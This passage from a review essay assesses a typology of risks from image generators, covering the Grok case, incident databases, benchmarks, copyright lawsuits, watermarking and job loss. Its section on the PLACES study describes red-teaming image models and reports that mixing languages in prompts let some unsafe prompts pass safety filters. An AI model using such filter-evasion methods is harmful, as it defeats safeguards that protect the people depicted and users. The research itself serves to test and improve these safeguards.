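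Katirai and colleagues place their seven groups of issues along the life cycle of a model to show where each problem arises and where someone could intervene. Sorting the Grok case this way draws attention to the decision to launch. Grok's image tool launched in July 2025, but its privacy assessment was not complete until March 2026, according to a summary of the Canadian findings on the legal news site Mondaq. The typology has no place to record that failure because its rows describe harms, not the decisions that led to them. But a life cycle that starts with data collection can also mislead here, because the photographs that mattered most entered the system through individual requests after release.

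The MIT AI Risk Repository, the database of published risk lists, classifies causes by whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether they did so intentionally, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The users who asked for the images are a human, intentional cause after deployment. The company that launched without adequate safeguards is also a human cause, but before deployment and perhaps unintentional. Both classifications are correct, and together they explain responsibility better than the typology's list of stakeholders does.

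The repository uses the same label for a user and a developer, however, so each description needs a note saying which one it refers to. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, criticise the repository for recording only coarse causes and omitting who tends to experience each harm, which makes it harder to set priorities. The repository does sort risks by subject in a separate taxonomy, so it can still distinguish sexual content from fraud, for example.

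UniSAFE (2026) sorts by type of content. That makes a case like Grok's easy to measure, because a classifier or a human rater can judge a picture without knowing its history. The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate could publish estimates within weeks for the same reason. But a rater cannot tell from content alone whether the person pictured consented. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini and a stranger's altered holiday photo could look alike to a rater, even though only the stranger was wronged.

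### What reported incidents show

Li and colleagues started from 499 reported incidents of harm involving generative AI, which they took from two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. They left out a third database because software compiles it automatically. For each incident, they recorded the kind of output, up to two groups of people harmed, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed. Two of the researchers practised on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently, and resolved their disagreements through discussion.

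When a report did not specify whether harm had occurred, the researchers assumed the worst case. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and the researchers coded it as if the decision had been wrong and the user had suffered as a result. The 499 incidents are therefore not all confirmed harms.

Systems that produce images accounted for 93 incidents, or 19%. Text accounted for 219, video for 76, audio for 49 and combinations for 62. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, about 40% of the total. It was the most common failure for every kind of output except text, where false statements presented as fact were more common. Among specific harms, the researchers counted 108 cases of impersonation or identity theft, 95 of political manipulation and 46 of sexualisation. These totals cover all kinds of output, so they do not show how common each harm is for image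 generators.

Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system. The largest group of harms, which includes impersonation and the loss of rights over one's work or likeness, fell on someone other than the user in all but one case. But Velázquez and colleagues had earlier analysed 639 incidents involving AI of every kind and found that most of the people harmed were interacting with the system themselves. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to a difference between generative and older AI. Some of it may come from method, since Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify their incidents, while Li and colleagues classified theirs by hand.

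These results support Bird and colleagues' decision to separate affected parties and data subjects from users, because a list of risks to users alone would miss most of the reported harm. The results also support making harmful misuse one of the three main categories, but they count against the decision not to record how each harm comes about. Under Li and colleagues' scheme, which does record this, the Grok case would probably appear as sexualisation of individuals other than the user, through malicious use.

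The incidents are poorer evidence about discrimination and exclusion, the typology's largest category. Li and colleagues found only 12 cases of stereotyping and one of job loss. But both databases define an incident as a single event, and a model that draws every nurse as a woman causes harm gradually, with no event to report. Li and colleagues also warn that deepfakes may be over-reported because they are sensational and easy to understand, and that failures inside companies may be under-reported because firms have little reason to publish them. They found 13 failures of safety guardrails, but the true number could easily be higher.

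Reporting bias may also explain why political manipulation appears twice as often as sexualisation, even though Wang and colleagues found far more models on offer for sexual content than for political deception. Fake pictures of politicians are meant for the public and journalists write about them, while someone who discovers a fake nude of herself has good reasons to keep it out of the news. A database of single events also doesn't show the size of an incident, so the whole Grok episode could be one entry, the same as one altered photo at one school.

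In every case where Li and colleagues knew which tool someone had used to make fake intimate images, it was built on an open model such as Stable Diffusion. They suspected that most of the worst applications were too. Grok is an important exception, because its developer ran the service and could change the rules at any time. For comparison, Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

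### Citation and adoption

Researchers have cited the typology more than they have used it. Weidinger and colleagues list it among nine works that map the risks of individual modalities, such as text, images or sound. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, repeat the list and cite the typology again as an example for text-to-image models. They assembled their own taxonomy from earlier literature, but its six risk areas resemble those of the 2021 language-model report more than the typology's three categories.

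Li and colleagues name the typology among 14 earlier taxonomies of AI harms, but they combined two of the others to make the list of harms they used to code incidents. A 2026 paper on recommender systems restates the typology's categories. The typology was not among the 43 documents the MIT repository started with, and two of its later updates, in December 2024 and December 2025, did not add it.

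One reason may be that the broadest categories of general taxonomies already cover image generators. Rauh and colleagues observe that the broad risk areas of multimodal systems are all known from text-only systems. A team evaluating a chatbot that can write, draw and speak will probably prefer one scheme for everything. But Rauh and colleagues argue that the same risk can take a different form in each modality. People remember images better than text, for example, so a violent or sexual picture may do more harm than a written description. They reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations published between 2018 and 2023, and the vast majority tested only text. The typology's narrower rows are more useful for writing the missing image tests, because six broad risk areas give little guidance on what to ask a model to draw.

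## The paper's open questions and recommendations, and where they stand

Bird and colleagues group the ways of reducing the risks into participatory, operational, technical and socio-legal measures, and see limits to all of them.

Participatory projects involve people in designing a model that affects them, for example by working with communities that existing data misrepresent to collect new images. Power differences can persist while those people are being consulted. Letting artists opt out of training helps only those who know that a developer has used their work.

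Operational measures concern how developers release a model. With a limited release, as with Google's Imagen, the developer may be able to withdraw the model if people misuse it. An open release lets many outsiders look for faults, but nobody can recall copies already downloaded. Neither approach corrects biased datasets or helps illustrators who have lost work.

Technical measures include filtering the training data, steering the model as it generates, editing prompts and watermarking the output. Filtering can make bias worse. For instance, if a filter for sexual images removes more pictures of women than of men, the model has fewer pictures of women to learn from. A watermark can show that a picture is generated, but it doesn't stop anyone from making or sharing it.

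Socio-legal measures include legislation, greater liability for companies and teaching people to assess media critically. Bird and colleagues expect some companies to resist for economic reasons, and they warn of conflicts with free speech. Their table has no column for remedies, so readers have to work out which measures might reduce a given risk.

### The eight questions and five recommendations

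Bird and colleagues end with eight open questions, shortened here:

1. How should data gathering and output moderation change to respect privacy, ownership and identity, including through deletion of data after training?
2. How can developers keep generated images from corrupting future datasets, and what makes a dataset good?
3. Who is responsible for harm, and how should victims be compensated?
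4. What is the best way to flag and reduce offensive use?
5. How should the technology be managed with respect to non-Western communities?
6. How can the environmental costs be reduced?
7. How can data and pictures keep a reliable "ground truth"?
8. What will image generation cost society over the long term?

The corruption of future datasets, like environmental cost, has no row in the table of 22 risks.

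The five recommendations are a shared benchmark, media literacy in schools, explicit consent from users before developers train on their data, clear copyright rules, and new safeguards against harmful images. None of them specifies who should act, so it is hard to judge whether anyone has carried them out. The consent recommendation is also too narrow because it covers only users. Many of the people who made the training images, or appear in them, have never used an image generator.

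### A shared benchmark

The call for a benchmark drew the quickest response. Bird and colleagues wanted an equivalent of HELM, a regularly updated set of tests for language models. Three months after the conference where they presented the typology, Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) introduced HEIM, which is built on HELM's code, in *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*. They tested 26 models on 62 sets of prompts and assessed 12 aspects, including image quality, bias and toxicity. Earlier studies had covered only 11% of the possible combinations of model and aspect.

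No model did well on everything. DALL-E 2 followed prompts best but had the second-worst result for gender bias. The least gender-biased model, minDALL-E, was one of the worst at following prompts.

HEIM also provided evidence on dialect bias, which has no citations in the typology's table. When Lee and colleagues rewrote captions in African American dialect or changed the gender of the people in them, human raters found that images from about half the models matched the captions less well. The drops were small. Openjourney, one of the more sensitive models, lost 0.25 points on a five-point scale when the dialect changed. Translating captions into Hindi had a much larger effect, lowering DALL-E 2's score by 2.64 points from 4.44.

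HEIM has no aspect for disinformation, the use of real people's likenesses or effects on work. Its efficiency score measures how long a model takes to make an image, not how much energy it uses. Emissions also depend on the hardware and the source of the electricity, so the question about environmental impact remains open. To answer it, developers would need to publish how much electricity they use for training and for generating images, and where they use it.

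Newer benchmarks concentrate on safety. According to *InGuard* (2026), they record which risks a prompt carries and how often it produces them, but not how severe each risk is. The typology doesn't rate severity either. Most of these benchmarks also contain only risky prompts, so they can't show whether a safer model has started to refuse harmless requests. One of them, Six-CD, keeps a risky prompt only if at least four of five generated images are unsafe. These prompts are useful for comparing defences but can't show how often ordinary users see unsafe images. *FVH-Bench* (2026) extends testing to images that are not overtly harmful.

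The recommendation has been partly met. Bird and colleagues wanted governments, vulnerable groups and the people in the images to help design the benchmark, but researchers at universities and technology companies built HEIM. They also wanted the benchmark to address the risks in their typology, but prompts can test only some of those risks. Researchers have to study job loss and moderators' distress, for example, among the people affected. For the risks that prompts can test, the next step would be to develop a severity scale with the people harmed.

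### Copyright and consent

Bird and colleagues listed lawsuits then pending, including *Getty Images v Stability AI* in England and *Andersen v Stability AI* in California. Neither case has yet produced a ruling on whether developers may train on copyrighted pictures without permission.

The English case went to trial in June 2025. Getty, a photo agency, dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It dropped its claim about copied outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them. Stability admitted for the purposes of the case that one training dataset included about 12.3 million Getty items (High Court of Justice, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, 2025). The judge declined to decide how many of Getty's works the models had been trained on, partly because filters might have removed some.

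Getty also relied on a UK law against importing an "infringing copy" of a work. It argued that Stable Diffusion was such a copy because training it in the UK would have infringed copyright, but Getty did not claim that the model stores its photographs. The judge rejected the claim because the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, were not infringing copies (Faegre Drinker, *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Getty won part of its trade mark claim, but the judge called those findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope".

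The copyright ruling may not be final. In December 2025, the same judge allowed Getty to appeal because the point was new and important and reasonable lawyers might disagree about it (High Court of Justice, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

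The Californian artists argue that Stable Diffusion contains their works, which Getty did not argue. In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed some of their claims in August 2024 but let the copyright claims continue. Loeb & Loeb's *Andersen v. Stability* (2024) reports that it did not matter at that stage that the works might exist in the model only as mathematical representations. The artists still have to prove their case. The experiments that extracted near copies from Stable Diffusion give them some support, but copies of a few heavily duplicated images do not show that the model contains any particular artist's work.

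In 2026 the judge twice postponed the hearing on summary judgment, which could decide claims without a trial. The hearing is now set for 29 September 2027, more than four and a half years after the artists sued, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). There is no trial date.

Three of the four companies in that case also face a newer lawsuit over about 104,000 car photographs. According to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), they argue that the training was fair use, the US exception that permits some unlicensed copying, and that the outputs copy only a photographic "look". The second argument also matters to artists whose style users imitate.

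The copyright question therefore remains open in both countries. A final ruling on fair use would settle much of it in the United States. The English appeal could decide whether developers can avoid liability by training abroad, but it won't decide whether training in the UK would be lawful.

Neither case can settle whether the people in the pictures must consent. Copyright does not protect the person photographed, so even a Getty victory would give that person no control. The question about deletion is also open. Blocking a prompt was enough to end Getty's claim about outputs, but it removes nothing from the training data. To show that deletion works, a developer would have to remove someone's pictures from a trained model and let outside researchers try to recover them.

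### Ground truth in images

Viewers need to know whether a picture shows a real event, and developers need to know whether a training image came from a camera or from another model. In 2023, image quality still helped viewers somewhat. HEIM's raters gave real photographs an average of 4.48 out of 5 for realism, while no model scored above 3.

Developers can add a visible or hidden watermark, or attach a provenance record, which is signed data about where a file came from and how it was edited. But a screenshot loses the record, and someone who runs an open model on their own machine can turn the watermark off.

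A visible watermark can also be false. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes drew the watermarks of Getty or its iStock service on generated pictures, which is why Getty won part of its trade mark claim. Someone who trusted the watermark could have mistaken the picture for an agency photograph. Lee and colleagues found that GigaGAN, which was trained on data filtered to remove watermarked images, almost never drew watermarks. Developers could use the same kind of filter to keep generated images out of future training data, if those images carry a mark that survives copying and editing.

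The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide image generators to mark the output in a form that software can detect, and requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it, with some exceptions. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving providers more time to mark the output of generators already on the market.

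Labels may not work even where the law requires them. Bird and colleagues cite research suggesting that labelling some content may change how much people trust unlabelled content. If viewers come to expect a label on every generated picture, an unlabelled fake may seem more convincing. People who intend to deceive are also the least likely to label their images. Labels also do little about images that harm without deceiving anyone, such as those Grok made.

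The question is only partly answered because marking methods and legal duties exist, but their effect on viewers is still unclear. Experiments on a real platform could test whether people believe genuine photographs, labelled fakes and unlabelled fakes. All three matter because labels that make people doubt some fakes might also make them trust unlabelled ones or stop believing real photographs.

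### Who loses work

Bird and colleagues ask why anyone would pay an artist if they can generate pictures in the artist's style for free. They expect already marginalised people to lose most, and suggest profits may be moving from women of colour in creative work to white men who run technology companies.

Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh's evidence is mainly about who works in each industry. They cite research suggesting that technology jobs may be even more skewed against women and racial minorities than creative jobs. This is relevant to who might gain from the change, but it doesn't show which artists are losing income. Losses could depend more on the type of work, for example if clients replace cheap stock pictures but still commission book covers from illustrators they know. Marginalised artists would then lose most only if more of them did the kind of work that clients replace.

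Bird and colleagues also point to people who are paid to appear in pictures. Sex workers receive nothing when an image generator trained on their images produces pornography. Companies might generate diverse faces for advertisements instead of hiring diverse human models. The advertisements would look inclusive, but the people they appear to represent would lose work.

The lawsuits have not measured these losses. Getty argued that people had used, or might use, Stable Diffusion instead of Getty's websites, but the judge did not need to decide this because the copyright claims had failed or been dropped. The Californian case may produce better evidence, since US courts consider the effect on the market for the original work when they assess fair use. The first expert reports are due on 8 December 2026. But even a good estimate of lost sales would not show how the losses were divided among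 artists.

The claim that marginalised people lose most from image generators remains open. To test it, researchers would need to track the same image makers' commissions and pay from before 2022 onwards, and compare them with those of freelancers whose work image generators cannot do. They would also need to record each person's type of work, country, gender and ethnicity. Counts of job advertisements could show a fall in demand, but not who lost work.

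### Non-Western users

The question about non-Western communities now has much better evidence. For *Going PLACES* (2026), Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. Students did red teaming, deliberately looking for prompts that made models fail. The team chose cities away from the main metropolitan centres and held workshops on AI safety and local norms before the students began.

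For each prompt, the students saw 12 images from several models, including versions of Stable Diffusion and Imagen. They submitted the images they considered harmful and explained the harm. The resulting dataset, PLACES, has 26,139 prompt-image pairs from at least 524 people.

Rastogi and colleagues compared PLACES with Adversarial Nibbler, an earlier online challenge in which an estimated 57% of participants were from North America. Only 83 prompts appeared in both. Surprisingly, 74% of the online prompts referred to a specific culture, compared with 58% in PLACES. But many of the online references were to art, while the PLACES students referred more often to food, ritual, places and social life. One participant also wrote a large share of the online prompts, so the comparison partly reflects that person's interests.

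Many failures were plain mistakes. A model asked for the Hindu goddess Saraswati gave her a guitar instead of a veena, a traditional string instrument. A request for an Ewe surgeon (the Ewe are a West African people) produced a white man operating on a sheep. Prompts about the gods worshipped in India produced only Hindu images. This last result is evidence of religious bias, for which the typology's table has no citations. The study also supports the table's row on miscommunication, which had only predictions.

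The students also objected to generated images that broke local rules, such as pictures of people wearing sandals in a temple or of peacocks kept as pets, which is illegal in India. Most safety filters would pass these images because they screen for sex, violence and hate. *Harm is not Universal* (2026) similarly calls for toxicity detection specific to each community.

Many of the students' prompts mixed English with a local language. Rastogi and colleagues translated these prompts fully into English and ran both versions through two automatic safety checks. Of the prompts that the ShieldGemma filter judged unsafe in English, about 39% passed in the mixed version. The share was about 25% for Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity.

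Mixing languages got some harmful prompts past the filters, as the team concludes, but almost as many prompts were judged unsafe only in the mixed version. Overall, ShieldGemma flagged 5.5% of the English versions and 4.9% of the mixed ones, and Perspective API flagged about 21% of both. The filters were therefore more inconsistent than lenient, and some of the inconsistency may come from the machine translation.

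PLACES cannot show how often these failures happen in ordinary use, because the students were looking for them. The training materials were in English and all the participants were students, so older people and those with less education may object to different things. The team used a language model to group the students' comments and acknowledges that it may have missed some non-Western themes.

PLACES partly answers the question, because it shows what can go wrong but not how a model should respond. Developers can correct the guitar and the sheep without offending anyone, but it is much harder to decide how to handle a request for a Christian choir singing carols outside a mosque in Hyderabad, which one participant flagged as harmful. Others might see the same picture as a sign of friendship between religions, and a model that avoided every local taboo would refuse many pictures that people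 elsewhere consider harmless. Sampling ordinary prompts from each region could show how common such conflicts are. To choose a response, developers would also need to ask people of different ages, religions and levels of education which images a model should refuse, and find out where they disagree.
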